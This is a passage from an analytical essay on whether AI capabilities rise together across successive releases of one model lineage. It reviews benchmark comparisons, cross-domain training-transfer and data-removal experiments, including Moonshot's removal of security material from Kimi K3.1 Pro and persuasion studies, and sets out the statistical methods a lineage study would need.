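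Millidge would need evidence that Anthropic used attack exercises, and that the same model would have been much worse at hacking without them. He also predicts that the same kind of training could bring existing open-weight models to a similar level within about a year. By October 2026 the best open-weight model was six or seven months behind closed ones at hacking, so open-weight models may already be close, but general improvements could also explain that. Even if attack training gave an older model the skill, this would show that such training is enough to produce it, not that Anthropic relied on it.

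### Anthropic's capability index

Anthropic tracks its successive models with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that adds hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. It does this to see whether progress is speeding up, particularly because AI has begun to accelerate AI research. Anthropic plots the index over time for models that set a new company record, fits one straight line up to a chosen model and another after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 would mean that progress had become twice as fast.

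For Mythos Preview, the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the line bends. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, reports that progress rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the bend at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the bend one release later, at Opus 4.6. The second ratio is so high because the later line is based on almost no data except Mythos Preview itself.

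Anthropic attributes the faster progress to specific advances by its human researchers, and interviewed them to confirm that AI had not contributed much. It has not said publicly what the advances were. They could have been general improvements or better ways to train particular skills, so this explanation does not settle the dispute about hacking.

The index could not test whether skills rise together, however precise it became, because it gives each model a single number. A model that improved at coding and got worse at persuasion would get a middling score, and the method would treat the mismatches as error. In the emotional-support study, for example, a reader who saw only the average would have missed the fall in advice restraint. Anthropic could test the lineage claim with the same data by publishing how far each benchmark score was above or below the index's prediction at every release.

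One of Anthropic's caveats suggests that the skills rose unevenly. The company is most uncertain about which benchmarks to include, because a different reasonable selection could give more or less weight to Mythos Preview's strengths. The selection would matter much less if every skill had risen at the same rate. It could still matter somewhat, because few benchmarks are hard enough for Mythos Preview, and results from a handful of tests are noisy.

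### Changing tests and selective reporting

Successive releases can only be compared on tests that stay the same, and few tests of fast-improving skills do. Mythos Preview solved every Cybench hacking challenge that Anthropic gave it, so no later model can show a gain on that test. When a model reaches the maximum score on a test, the skill being tested will seem to stop improving while others continue. Epoch AI thinks this is partly why some people saw little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 until harder benchmarks showed a gap.

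Developers replace their tests over time, which interrupts the series of comparable scores. Anthropic reported three hacking benchmarks for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and five for Opus 5 in July, but only one, which involves flaws in the Firefox browser, appears in both lists. Published scores can also change. Opus 4.6 scored 67% on CyberGym when Anthropic compared it with Mythos Preview, but Epoch AI later used a revised figure of 74%. That 7-point revision is almost half the 16-point gain Anthropic had reported between the two models.

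Companies also decide which skills to report and in how much detail. They disclose some declines, as when Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some respects at responding to users who talk about suicide and self-harm. But nobody outside the company knows which other skills it measured. Independent researchers are selective too, because a model that gets worse makes a more interesting paper than one that improves as expected. We therefore can't estimate how common regressions are from the published ones, unless a study covers every release in its sample, as Huang and colleagues tried to do.

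There is even less evidence on skills related to persuasion. Anthropic tested a version of Opus 5 with reduced safety training on running an online influence campaign, and concluded that it was well below the level needed to run one by itself. This result does not show whether Opus 5 was better at influence than Opus 4.8, because a model can improve a great deal and still be well below a threshold, and because Anthropic had updated the test.

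## Experiments that train or remove one skill and measure the others

Suppose researchers train one of two identical copies of a model on maths problems, then test both on programming. The copies share their pretraining, size and architecture, so any difference in their programming results must come from the maths training or from chance. Comparing successive releases can't isolate a cause in this way.

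Some experiments add training on one skill and measure whether other skills improve. Other experiments remove the material that teaches a skill and keep the rest of the training the same. Removal comes closer to testing whether general improvement causes a skill to rise without work aimed at it. If a developer removes everything that teaches hacking and the new model still hacks better than its predecessor, something else in the training must have raised the skill.

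### Practice in maths, code and other subjects

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train three versions of a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, each on 40,000 problems. They trained one version on maths, one on programming and one on other subjects, then tested all three on 16 benchmarks of maths, programming and "knowledge-intensive reasoning", which covers questions about medicine, law, finance and facts in tables.

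Training on maths improved both maths and programming but lowered scores on the knowledge questions. Training on programming also lowered those scores, and it helped maths less reliably than maths training helped programming. The version trained on other subjects got better at maths, stayed about the same at programming and got worse at the knowledge questions.

That last result makes it harder to conclude that maths and programming don't transfer to knowledge-heavy reasoning, because even practice on knowledge questions didn't raise the knowledge scores. Hu and colleagues think that law, medicine and finance have too little reasoning in common for practice in one to help with another. Alternatively, such a small model may lack the necessary facts, which practice at reasoning would not supply.

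The maths version gained 3.1 percentage points in maths and lost 1.8 on the other tests combined. When the researchers repeated the maths training on a different model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it gained 6.5 points in maths and 1.4 on the other tests. They treat the two results as alike because maths improved by about five points more than the other skills in both models. But the other skills fell slightly in the first model and rose slightly in the second, and that difference matters more than the five-point gap for the claim about skill changes within one lineage.

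The same study compares 18 published models with the models their developers started from. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 points in the domains the developers had trained and fell by 3.2 points in other domains. Three models account for all of that fall, each losing 23 to 28 points. The other 15 gained an average of 1.3 points in those other domains.

Some of the large losses may have little to do with skill. One of the three models, Fino1-8B, fell from 3.3% to 1.3% on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions answered with yes, no or maybe. Guessing would score far more than 3.3%, so even the original model must usually have failed to answer in the form the scoring program required.

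### Which skills gain from other training

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) widened the comparison to six domains in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time. Scores in maths, code and science rose even when the model was trained on a different domain. Scores in logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation" (predicting a program's output without running it) rose little unless the model was trained on that domain.

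Cheng, Hao and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data already included a lot of maths, code and science, so almost any reinforcement learning brought out those skills. This explanation fits the results, but the team did not test it by varying the pretraining data. Even in these three domains, most of the improvement was on easier tests. Scores on AIME, a hard maths competition, and LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, rose much less after training in other domains.

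In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with a newer, smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base. They trained it on 5,000 problems from one of four domains. The puzzles were of 36 types, but the logic problems were all of one type, in which some characters always lie and the others always tell the truth. The table shows the gain in percentage points.

| Practice | Maths test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
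|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

All 16 changes are positive, which is consistent with broad transfer, but transfer mostly ran in one direction. Logic practice improved maths almost as much as maths practice did, while maths practice improved logic by only 9.0 points, compared with 76.6 from logic practice.

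The largest effects on untrained skills come from *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025), a collection of over 100 programs that generate problems and check the answers. Training a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on algorithmic tasks, such as searching and following procedures, raised its algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9% and its geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. Training on algebra or games lowered its score on ARC, a set of visual pattern puzzles written out as text, by just over two percentage points in each case.

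### New skill or better-formed answers

Practice at games raised the 3-billion-parameter model's algebra score by 21.8 points. In a related experiment, though, practice at some games raised its score on an unpractised game from 0% to only 3.3%. It is hard to see what skill learned from games would help so much with algebra and so little with another game, so the model may instead have picked up habits that help on any test, such as working through a problem in steps or putting the answer where the scoring program checks for it.

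The science column in the table above has the same weakness. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base scored about 10% on GPQA, where guessing among the four options would give 25%. Maths training raised its score to 19.6%, which is still worse than guessing. The model could have made that gain by answering in the required format more often, without getting better at science.

In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) gave the same training to two versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The base version had only been pretrained, while the instruct version had already learned to follow requests. The figures are percentages, and the ranges cover three sets of maths problems.

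| Version | Puzzles, before | Puzzles, after maths practice | Coding, before | Coding, after maths practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.1 | 21.1 to 24.1 | 67.5 | 29.6 to 64.2 |
| Instruct | 20.8 | 25.8 to 27.3 | 72.9 | 65.8 to 70.5 |

In the base version, maths practice seems to have a large effect in both directions. Most of the gain in puzzles came from one test, Zebra, in which a model uses clues to work out who lives in which house and similar facts. The base version scored 0.3% on it before training and 18% to 21% afterwards. Programming practice raised the score to 31.2%, and the instruct version scored 31.5% with no extra practice. The base model could probably solve some of these puzzles from the start but couldn't present its answers properly.

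The losses in coding look similar. After practice on one set of maths problems, the base version's score rose from 70% to 82% on HumanEval but fell from 65% to 39% on MBPP. Both tests involve writing short Python programs, so a real change in programming skill should have moved both scores in the same direction. Li and colleagues warn that scores can drop severely when prompts are laid out differently in training and testing.

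The instruct version's results are more relevant to successive releases, which can all answer in the right form. Its scores changed much less. Maths training raised its puzzle scores by 5 to 7 points and lowered its coding scores by 2 to 7 points. Programming training raised its score on MATH500, a standard set of maths problems, from 69% to 72%. So some transfer remains once a model can follow instructions, but it is modest and sometimes negative.

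### The order of training

Developers add new training to models that are already heavily trained, so the effect of one skill on another may depend on which was trained first. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on two domains, one after the other, then measured its performance on both.

| Training | Maths | Science |
|---|---|---|
| One domain only | 82.8% | 38.3% |
| Maths, then science | 83.3% | 40.8% |
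| Science, then maths | 77.8% | 25.4% |

The model trained on the same problems in both sequences, but its final science score was 15 points lower when science came first. The maths practice that followed had brought the score back down almost to the level of guessing. In the single-domain experiment, by contrast, maths practice raised the science score of an untrained model.

The differences were larger with three domains. Training on science, then maths, then logic gave a logic score of 63.8%, even though logic came last. The reverse order gave 87.3%. Mixing all three gave 95.4% in logic and the best science score, though the best sequence gave a slightly higher maths score. Cheng, Hao and colleagues also found that training on a mixture of all six of their domains worked about as well for each domain as training on that domain alone, or better. The mixture contained six times as many problems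 as each single-domain set, but no more from any one domain.

A large developer that trains on many domains at once may therefore avoid most of the interference seen in these experiments. A developer that adds one specialised stage at the end of training is more likely to damage a skill it isn't measuring. The difficulty of the training problems also matters. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues replaced a general set of maths problems with harder ones, the resulting model scored 5.9 points higher on AIME but 9.2 points lower on HumanEval. It scored only 0.4 points lower on the harder LiveCodeBench, so it had not lost programming ability in general.

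### Why the same practice can help one model and harm another

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two larger models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the same 48,000 maths problems for 200 steps each. Both became better at maths, but on many other tasks one improved while the other declined. For example, Qwen's success rate on BoxNet, a Reasoning Gym task, rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, while Gemma's fell.

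Their explanation is that a model first chooses a strategy, such as searching through every possibility or reducing a problem to an equation, and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning makes the strategies that worked during training more likely and the rest less likely. Performance on a new task then depends on whether the favoured strategies work there and how often the model used each one before training.

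An invented example shows how this could produce opposite results. Models J and K can each use four strategies (A, B, C and D) on a new task, and always carry them out correctly. Maths practice favours A and B, and only A and C solve the new task.

| Strategy | Favoured by practice | Solves the new task | J before | J after | K before | K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | 40% | 80% | 10% | 20% |
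| B | Yes | No | 10% | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| C | No | Yes | 10% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| D | No | No | 40% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Success rate | | | 50% | 80% | 50% | 20% |

After practice removes C and D, each model divides its choices between A and B in the same ratio as before. That ratio is 40 to 10 for J and 10 to 40 for K, so J now uses A 80% of the time and K uses it 20% of the time. Both models started with the same success rate on the new task and had the same practice, but J's success rate rose by 30 points and K's fell by 30.

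Cheng, Huang and colleagues prove a result of this form for a simplified model of training, in which the least favoured strategies eventually disappear. To check for narrowing in a real model, they collected 16 solutions to each of 240 questions from Qwen before and after its maths training, and used a language model to sort the solutions by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the later solutions used a strategy that hadn't appeared among the 16 earlier ones, although some of those strategies may have been rare before rather than absent.

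That supports the idea that practice changes a model's preferences among strategies. It doesn't show that the change caused Gemma's losses, because the analysis covered only Qwen's solutions. If the explanation is right, no single table of transfer effects will apply to every lineage. A developer would have to measure how coding practice affects persuasion in its own models, and might have to repeat the measurement after changing the base model.

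### Removing a subject from the training text

Reinforcement learning builds on a model already trained on text about almost everything. To find out how a skill depends on one kind of text, researchers can train a model without that text. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on the same text after filtering out biology documents that could help someone make a weapon.

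The filtered models did much worse on questions about hazardous biology, but their scores on general tests hardly changed. The gap was hard to close, even with further training on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. General improvement during training had therefore not supplied this knowledge, at least in models of this size.

Specific facts are easy to separate from other skills, because a model can't work out the properties of a particular virus from grammar and algebra. The filtered models could still use the hazardous information when it was in the prompt, so they lacked the facts but kept a general ability to read and apply them. A skill that consists mostly of that general ability, as persuasion might, would be much harder to filter out.

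### Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without security material

Hacking depends partly on knowing specific facts, such as how a known type of attack works, and partly on understanding code. The Chinese company Moonshot AI has published a rare comparison that is relevant to how much each matters. According to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company made its October 2026 model by training Kimi K3 further, using much more computing power for post-training.

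Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that, by Moonshot's account, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as the company scaled up post-training. Moonshot traced this to security-related text in the mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both from the training of the model it planned to release, but kept general coding tasks. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company's stated aim was to avoid releasing weights that would extend the limits of AI hacking ability.

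Moonshot measured the effect with its own test of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. For each task, the model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing.

| Model | Post-training | Security material in the new training | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Earlier, smaller | Not applicable | 33% |
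| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | Much larger | Removed | 81.0% |
| Comparison checkpoint | Much larger | Kept | 90.5% |

The 90.5% is therefore the score of a separate checkpoint that trained with the security material, not an earlier score of the released model. The K3 figure comes from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

The score rose by 57.5 points from K3 to the comparison checkpoint. The released model gained 48 of those points without the security material, so by simple subtraction, 83% of the gain seems to come from everything else and 17% from the security material. If each skill needed its own work, the released model should have stayed much closer to 33%.

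But these percentages depend on how Moonshot scored the test. It allowed three attempts at each task, which leaves a strong model's score little room to rise. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the three scores would correspond to single-attempt success rates of about 12%, 43% and 54%, and the security material would account for 28% of the gain. With three attempts, removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%.

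Subtraction also works only if the two contributions simply add together. Moonshot measured what the security material adds to a model that already has all the other new training. If it had given K3 that material alone, the score might have risen by much more than 9.5 points, because K3 had more left to learn. Experience with ordinary bugs and exercises in exploiting them can teach some of the same things. If they do, removing either one will make it look less important than it is.

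The 48 points are even harder to interpret because Moonshot changed so much else after K3. It ran reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains and reworked the entire training system, including how the model handles long contexts. It also kept the general coding tasks, some of which may involve finding and fixing the kinds of errors that attackers exploit. "Everything else" therefore covers more than security exercises but less than general intelligence. K3.1 Pro also started from K3, so it would have kept whatever K3 had learned about security.

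K3 may also have been an unusually low starting point. NIST, the US standards agency, published tests by American and British government evaluators in which K3 was far behind the leading models at developing exploits. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. A US official has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this might explain the weakness. If K3 was weak at hacking relative to its general ability, part of the jump to 81% was catching up.

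The comparison between 81.0% and 90.5% isolates the effect of the security material much better, if the two models had the same amount of training and differed only in that material. Outsiders can't check the comparison checkpoint or the internal test. Moonshot also had some incentive to show that its precaution worked, but a company inventing a result to impress people would probably have claimed a reduction larger than 9.5 points.

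Taken at face value, the result is good evidence for the causal reading for hacking, since hacking skill more than doubled after Moonshot removed the material aimed at it. This makes Anthropic's similar explanation of Mythos Preview more plausible. But such explanations can be imprecise. Maier writes that nobody had trained the Kimi model to hack on purpose, yet its reinforcement learning included security tasks until Moonshot removed them.

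### Persuasion and model size

A program can't score persuasion, so researchers have to measure it on people. In the largest study so far, published in *Science* in 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran experiments with nearly 77,000 people in the UK, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. They measured how much a conversation with a model changed people's opinions.

Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Models trained with ten times the computing power changed people's opinions by about 1.6 percentage points more. To separate the effect of size from that of post-training, the researchers gave open models of different sizes the same conversational training, which didn't aim at persuasion. Persuasiveness still rose with size, as the causal reading predicts.

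Work aimed at persuasion had larger effects. Post-training for persuasion increased opinion change by up to 51%. One method, in which a second model picked the most persuasive of several possible replies, made a Llama model with 8 billion parameters about as persuasive as GPT-4o. A prompt telling a model to fill its argument with facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than a basic instruction to persuade did.

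Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by about 3.5 points in persuasiveness. Each tenfold increase in computing power adds 1.6 points, so a developer would need more than a hundred times the computing power to get the same gain from scale. The two versions presumably share most of their pretraining, so post-training probably caused the difference. It is unclear whether OpenAI was trying to make the model more persuasive, and the gain could be a by-product of making it more informative or more pleasant to talk to.

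The study also found that the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate. A lineage could therefore become more persuasive but less accurate, even though one might expect larger models with ordinary training to improve at both.

These results predict that if a developer trains a larger model without targeting persuasion, the model will become slightly more persuasive, and someone else could make it much more persuasive with a prompt or some extra training. Kimi K3.1 Pro showed the opposite pattern for hacking, which improved a lot from other training and less from material aimed at hacking. The measures are too different for an exact comparison, but we would expect this contrast if hacking has more in common than persuasion with the coding tasks that developers already train.

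### From small experiments to large models

The table collects the main effects. Changes are in percentage points unless it states otherwise.

| Study | Skill trained or removed | Skill measured | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Maths practice, 1.5-billion-parameter model | Programming and knowledge questions combined | −1.8 |
| Li and colleagues | Maths practice, instruct version | Puzzles | +4.9 to +6.5 |
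| Li and colleagues | Maths practice, instruct version | Coding | −2.3 to −7.1 |
| Yang and colleagues | Logic practice | Maths | +24.2 |
| Yang and colleagues | Maths practice after science practice | Science | −12.9 |
| Stojanovski and colleagues | Algorithmic practice | Algebra | +29.1 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Hazardous biology text removed | Hazardous biology | Large fall |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Hazardous biology text removed | General tests | Little change |
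| Moonshot AI | Security material removed | Exploiting software flaws | −9.5 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Post-training for persuasion | Persuasion | Up to 51% more opinion change |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Post-training for persuasion | Factual accuracy | Lower |

Apart from Moonshot's, the controlled training experiments mostly used small models. The reinforcement learning studies trained models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, often for only a few hundred steps, while K3.1 Pro has nearly 3 trillion parameters. Nobody knows whether transfer is stronger at that size. Cheng, Hao and colleagues found a similar pattern at 7 and 32 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues found that larger models gained more in the domain they were trained on than in other domains, and that this gap widened during training before levelling off. Both results give some reason to doubt that scale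 alone would make training on one skill improve all the others, but neither study tested a model close to the size of a leading one.

The choice of skills is a more serious limitation. Researchers picked maths, code, logic and science because a program can check the answers. None of these experiments trained a model to code and then measured whether it could persuade people. So the transfer from maths to code is weak evidence about persuasion, as is the lack of transfer from maths to questions about law.

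Removal experiments are also easy to overinterpret. O'Brien and colleagues separated hazardous biology from general ability by filtering an entire training collection, and Moonshot did the same for part of its model's hacking skill by removing security material at two stages. Both show that a developer can hold one skill back while others improve. But most developers leave such material in, and Moonshot's ordinary training mix had included the security text and tasks it removed. If Moonshot had released the comparison checkpoint instead, hacking skill would have risen along with coding, and nobody outside the company could have told how much of the increase came from the security material.

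## What a study of single lineages would have to measure

Comparisons of successive releases can show whether skills rise together, but seldom why. Controlled experiments can identify the cause, but most have used small models and skills that a program can score. To settle the lineage claim, researchers would have to test many versions from several lineages on the same broad set of skills, then run controlled experiments on copies of a single model.

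### Which models and which skills

The study needs at least five lineages from different developers, with ten or more versions in each. Researchers should choose the versions before they see any scores, because the choice can reverse a trend. For example, *The One-Word Census* measured how unusual each model's one-word answers were. Answers tended to become more conventional over the first nine Claude releases (the rank correlation between release order and unusualness was −0.53), but less conventional within the Opus tier when the newest generation was included (0.57).

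The tasks should cover three groups of skills.

| Group | Examples | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Skills that developers train | Coding, maths | To measure how far the lineage has advanced |
| Power-relevant skills | Hacking, persuasion, strategy, AI research | To answer the main question |
| Skills that developers probably neglect | Learning an invented board game, predicting which joke a child will prefer | To see what rises without work aimed at it |

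Each skill needs at least two tests in different formats, because scores on tests that share a format can be related even if the tests measure different skills. Hardy and colleagues found that some pairs of leaderboard questions were still related after they accounted for general ability and each question's benchmark. Some of their statistical models also fitted well after they shuffled the questions among the benchmarks, so a good fit doesn't prove that a group of questions measures the skill it is named after.

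The tasks also have to be private, so that developers can't train on them. But testing a commercial model means sending the tasks to the company that runs it. The researchers would need the company to agree not to keep them, and should hold some tasks back until the end.

### Testing old and new versions alike

Comparing a new model's scores with scores from an earlier test can be misleading. Huang and colleagues wrote in a draft that advice restraint had fallen by 0.63 points between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but the two models had only four test scenarios in common. When the researchers retested both models on the same 30 scenarios, advice restraint rose by 0.30 points, and the other eight qualities they measured also rose, by varying amounts.

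The study should test every version with the same tools and prompts, and it should use more than one set of prompts because the choice affects how many losses appear. Yu and colleagues asked models to grade search results. In nearly all the model families they tested, checking each passage against a list of questions caused more losses between versions than direct instructions did. Testing each version again with the best prompt the researchers can find for it would help distinguish a lost ability from a change in default behavior.

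Researchers have to repeat each test and estimate the noise separately for each version, because the same settings can produce different amounts of randomness in different versions. *The One-Word Census* asked two DeepSeek versions each question eight times at the same temperature, the setting that controls how varied a model's answers are. The older version gave eight identical answers in 35 of 96 categories, and the newer one did so in 7.

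The tests can drift too, especially when people do the judging. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) recommend repeatedly testing a frozen copy when evaluating AI systems that modify themselves. If the copy's scores change, the cause must be noise or a change in the test.

Persuasion would be the most expensive skill to measure. Suppose one version changes people's opinions by 1.6 points more than another, which is the difference estimated earlier for ten times the computing power. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, the study would need about 2,450 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Testing fifty versions would take more than 120,000 people, so it might make sense to measure persuasion only at the start, middle and end of each lineage.

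Finally, the study needs a record of what changed in each training recipe, including the training text, the computing power, the post-training tasks and the skills the developer was trying to improve. Pu and colleagues also recommend keeping failed branches. If a developer discards every candidate with a weak coding score, coding skill will seem never to fall.

### Two sets of loadings

The study could then compare differences between lineages with changes inside them by fitting one equation to each skill:

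score = average + between-lineage loading × lineage position + within-lineage loading × version's departure + error

A lineage's position is how far its general capability is above or below that of the other lineages. A version's departure is how far it is above or below its own lineage's average. The error includes noise and any lasting quirk of a lineage, such as being unusually good at one skill.

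Jak and Jorgensen (2017), in *Relating Measurement Invariance, Cross-Level Invariance, and Multilevel Reliability*, explain this kind of model using children in classrooms. The method divides the covariances into between-class and within-class parts, then fits a factor model to each. If the two sets of loadings are equal, researchers can treat the two factors as parts of one underlying trait. Here is an invented AI example in which the loadings differ.

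| Skill | Between-lineage loading | Within-lineage loading |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 10 | 10 |
| Maths | 8 | 8 |
| Persuasion | 6 | 1 |

The coding loading is the same in both columns because researchers have to fix one loading to set the factor's unit, so only the sizes of the other loadings relative to it are informative. If one lineage is 10 points better than another at coding, we would expect it to be 6 points more persuasive, but if a new version is 10 points better at coding than its predecessor, we would expect it to be only 1 point more persuasive. Someone who used the first column to predict the next release would therefore expect a gain in persuasiveness six times too large.

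To test whether the loadings are equal, researchers fit the model twice, first letting the two columns differ and then forcing them to match. If the second version fits much worse, the loadings differ. *Within- and between-person factor structure of the Oldenburg Burnout Inventory* describes this test on a burnout questionnaire that people answered repeatedly. Forcing the loadings to match increased the measure of misfit by 51, when chance alone would add about 8. But another measure of fit, which adjusts for the model's complexity, hardly changed. A study of AI should therefore report how much the loadings differ, as well as whether they differ.

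Researchers also have to compare raw loadings, because standardised loadings, which many studies report, depend on the noise at each level. Suppose the raw loading for persuasion is 6 both between and within lineages, and both factors have a variance of 1. If the error variance is 0 between lineages and 64 within them, the standardised loadings are 1.0 and 0.6, even though the underlying relationship is identical. Jak and Jorgensen describe a study of human groups that made the mistake of comparing standardised loadings and concluded that its trait belonged mainly to groups, although 62% of the variance was between individuals.

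Five lineages are too few to estimate between-lineage loadings for a dozen skills. A study could estimate those loadings from a larger set of lineages with only a few releases each, and estimate the within-lineage loadings from the lineages with long records. A simpler check is to predict each version's persuasion score from its other scores, using either the pattern across lineages or the pattern in its own lineage's earlier versions, and compare the predictions. When Schmiedek and colleagues did this with people's daily results, a person's own pattern gave the best predictions, the average within-person pattern came second and the pattern between people came last.

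### Keeping or removing the trend

Most skills improve over time, so the researchers have to decide how to handle the trend. In this invented lineage, coding rises by an average of 10 points per release and persuasion by 6.

| Version | Coding | Persuasion | Coding, trend removed | Persuasion, trend removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 28 | +2 | −2 |
| 2 | 48 | 38 | −2 | +2 |
| 3 | 58 | 44 | −2 | +2 |
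| 4 | 72 | 46 | +2 | −2 |

The correlation between coding and persuasion is 0.89 with the trend included and −1 with it removed. Both skills rise over the four releases, which fits the descriptive reading, but a version that is unusually good at coding for its place in the series is unusually bad at persuasion. Perhaps the developer has a fixed budget and divides it differently between the two skills each time.

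In Schmiedek and colleagues' study, the average person's perceptual speed had a loading of 0.55 on the general factor when the data included improvement with practice, and −0.06 after the researchers removed slow trends. Speed and memory improved together over six months, but memory did not tend to be better on days when speed was better.

If a developer steadily increases its computing power and every skill rises as a result, removing the trend also removes the effect of computing power. Keeping the trend mixes that effect with the effects of everything else the developer did over the same years. Removing the trend is therefore no better a test of cause than keeping it. The study should report results with and without the trend and leave the question of cause to experiments.

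### How many versions are enough

Ten versions of one lineage provide very little evidence about a correlation. Suppose coding and persuasion correlate at 0.5 across them. The usual confidence interval for that correlation uses Fisher's transformation, which *Assessing time series correlation significance* describes. The transformation converts a correlation into a number whose standard deviation is about 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of independent observations.

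Fisher's transformation converts a correlation of 0.5 to 0.549. With ten versions, the standard deviation is 1/√7, or 0.378, so the 95% interval extends 0.741 either side, from −0.191 to 1.290. Converted back to correlations, the interval runs from −0.19 to 0.86. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a weak negative relationship to a very strong positive one.

Even that interval is too narrow, because successive versions are not independent. A model that is strong for its lineage probably has a strong successor. Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, show that ignoring this kind of dependence can produce many false positives. They correlated activity in one region of a person's brain with activity in 114 regions of someone else's. The two were unrelated, so about 5% of the correlations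 should have looked significant by chance. Under the standard method 35% did, because brain activity at one moment resembles activity at the next. Their correction reduced this to 2.6%.

An early correction, which the statistician Maurice Bartlett proposed in 1935, estimates how many independent observations a series is worth:

n × (1 − ab) / (1 + ab)

Here a is the correlation between one version's coding score and the next version's, and b is the same for persuasion. If both are 0.5, ten versions provide only as much information as six independent ones. The formula assumes that the scores have no trend and that the two skills are unrelated, so it is a rough guide here. Using gains instead of scores doesn't avoid the problem, because random error often makes a and b both negative for gains, and their product is still positive.

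Pooling several lineages helps much more. Bakdash and Marusich (2017), in *Repeated Measures Correlation*, describe a method that fits parallel lines to the data from different individuals, letting each line have its own height. The degrees of freedom, which measure how much independent information is available, are

N(k − 1) − 1

for N lineages with k versions each. One lineage of ten versions has 8, while five such lineages have 44.

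| Data | 95% interval around a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 10 independent versions of one lineage | −0.19 to 0.86 |
| 10 versions worth 6 independent ones | −0.52 to 0.93 |
| 5 lineages of 10 independent versions | 0.25 to 0.69 |
| 5 lineages of 10 versions, each lineage worth 6 | 0.14 to 0.74 |
| 50 checkpoints of one run, with a and b at 0.9 | −0.64 to 0.95 |

Pooling can work even with two versions per lineage if there are enough lineages. Bakdash and Marusich reanalysed brain scans taken twice, about five years apart, from 72 people. Two scans are too few to give a useful correlation for one person, but the pooled scans showed that part of the brain shrank as people aged, with a correlation of −0.70 (interval −0.81 to −0.56). Across people of different ages, the correlation was only about −0.4.

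However, pooling describes only what the lineages have in common. If persuasion rises with coding in some lineages and falls in others, the pooled correlation may be near zero, just as it would be if the skills were unrelated in every lineage. The researchers should plot each lineage separately before they interpret the pooled correlation.

The last row of the table shows how little data extra checkpoints can add, even though they seem easy to get. Neighbouring checkpoints are so similar that 50 of them may be worth only five independent ones. They also come from one recipe, so even a thousand of them would show precisely what happens as a model learns more of the same text, but not what happens when the developer changes the text.

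### Saturation and arbitrary units

All these calculations require a point to represent the same amount of skill everywhere on a scale, which is rarely true of benchmarks. Moving from 40% to 50% on a coding test may take a much larger or smaller improvement in skill than moving from 85% to 95%, and nobody has an independent measure of coding skill to check this against.

The choice of unit can reverse a change correlation. Suppose researchers measure a lineage's coding by the longest task it can complete.

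| Version | Longest task | Gain in doublings | Gain in minutes | Gain in persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 minute | | | |
| 2 | 8 minutes | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 32 minutes | 2 | 24 | 2 |
| 4 | 64 minutes | 1 | 32 | 3 |

The gains in persuasion correlate at −1 with the gains in doublings and at 0.98 with the gains in minutes. The same problem arises with real figures. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete 293-minute tasks half the time, and that Opus 4.6 could do the same with 719-minute tasks. That one release added more minutes than all earlier progress combined, but it was an advance of 1.3 doublings.

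Capability indices don't solve this, because the sizes of their intervals depend on the S-shaped curve that their designers assume. Another curve could fit the scores about as well and stretch some gains more than others. Adding many hard coding tests to an index will also make a lineage that is good at coding appear to speed up in general capability. Researchers who compare coding with general capability should therefore leave coding out of the index, so that they don't correlate the skill with itself.

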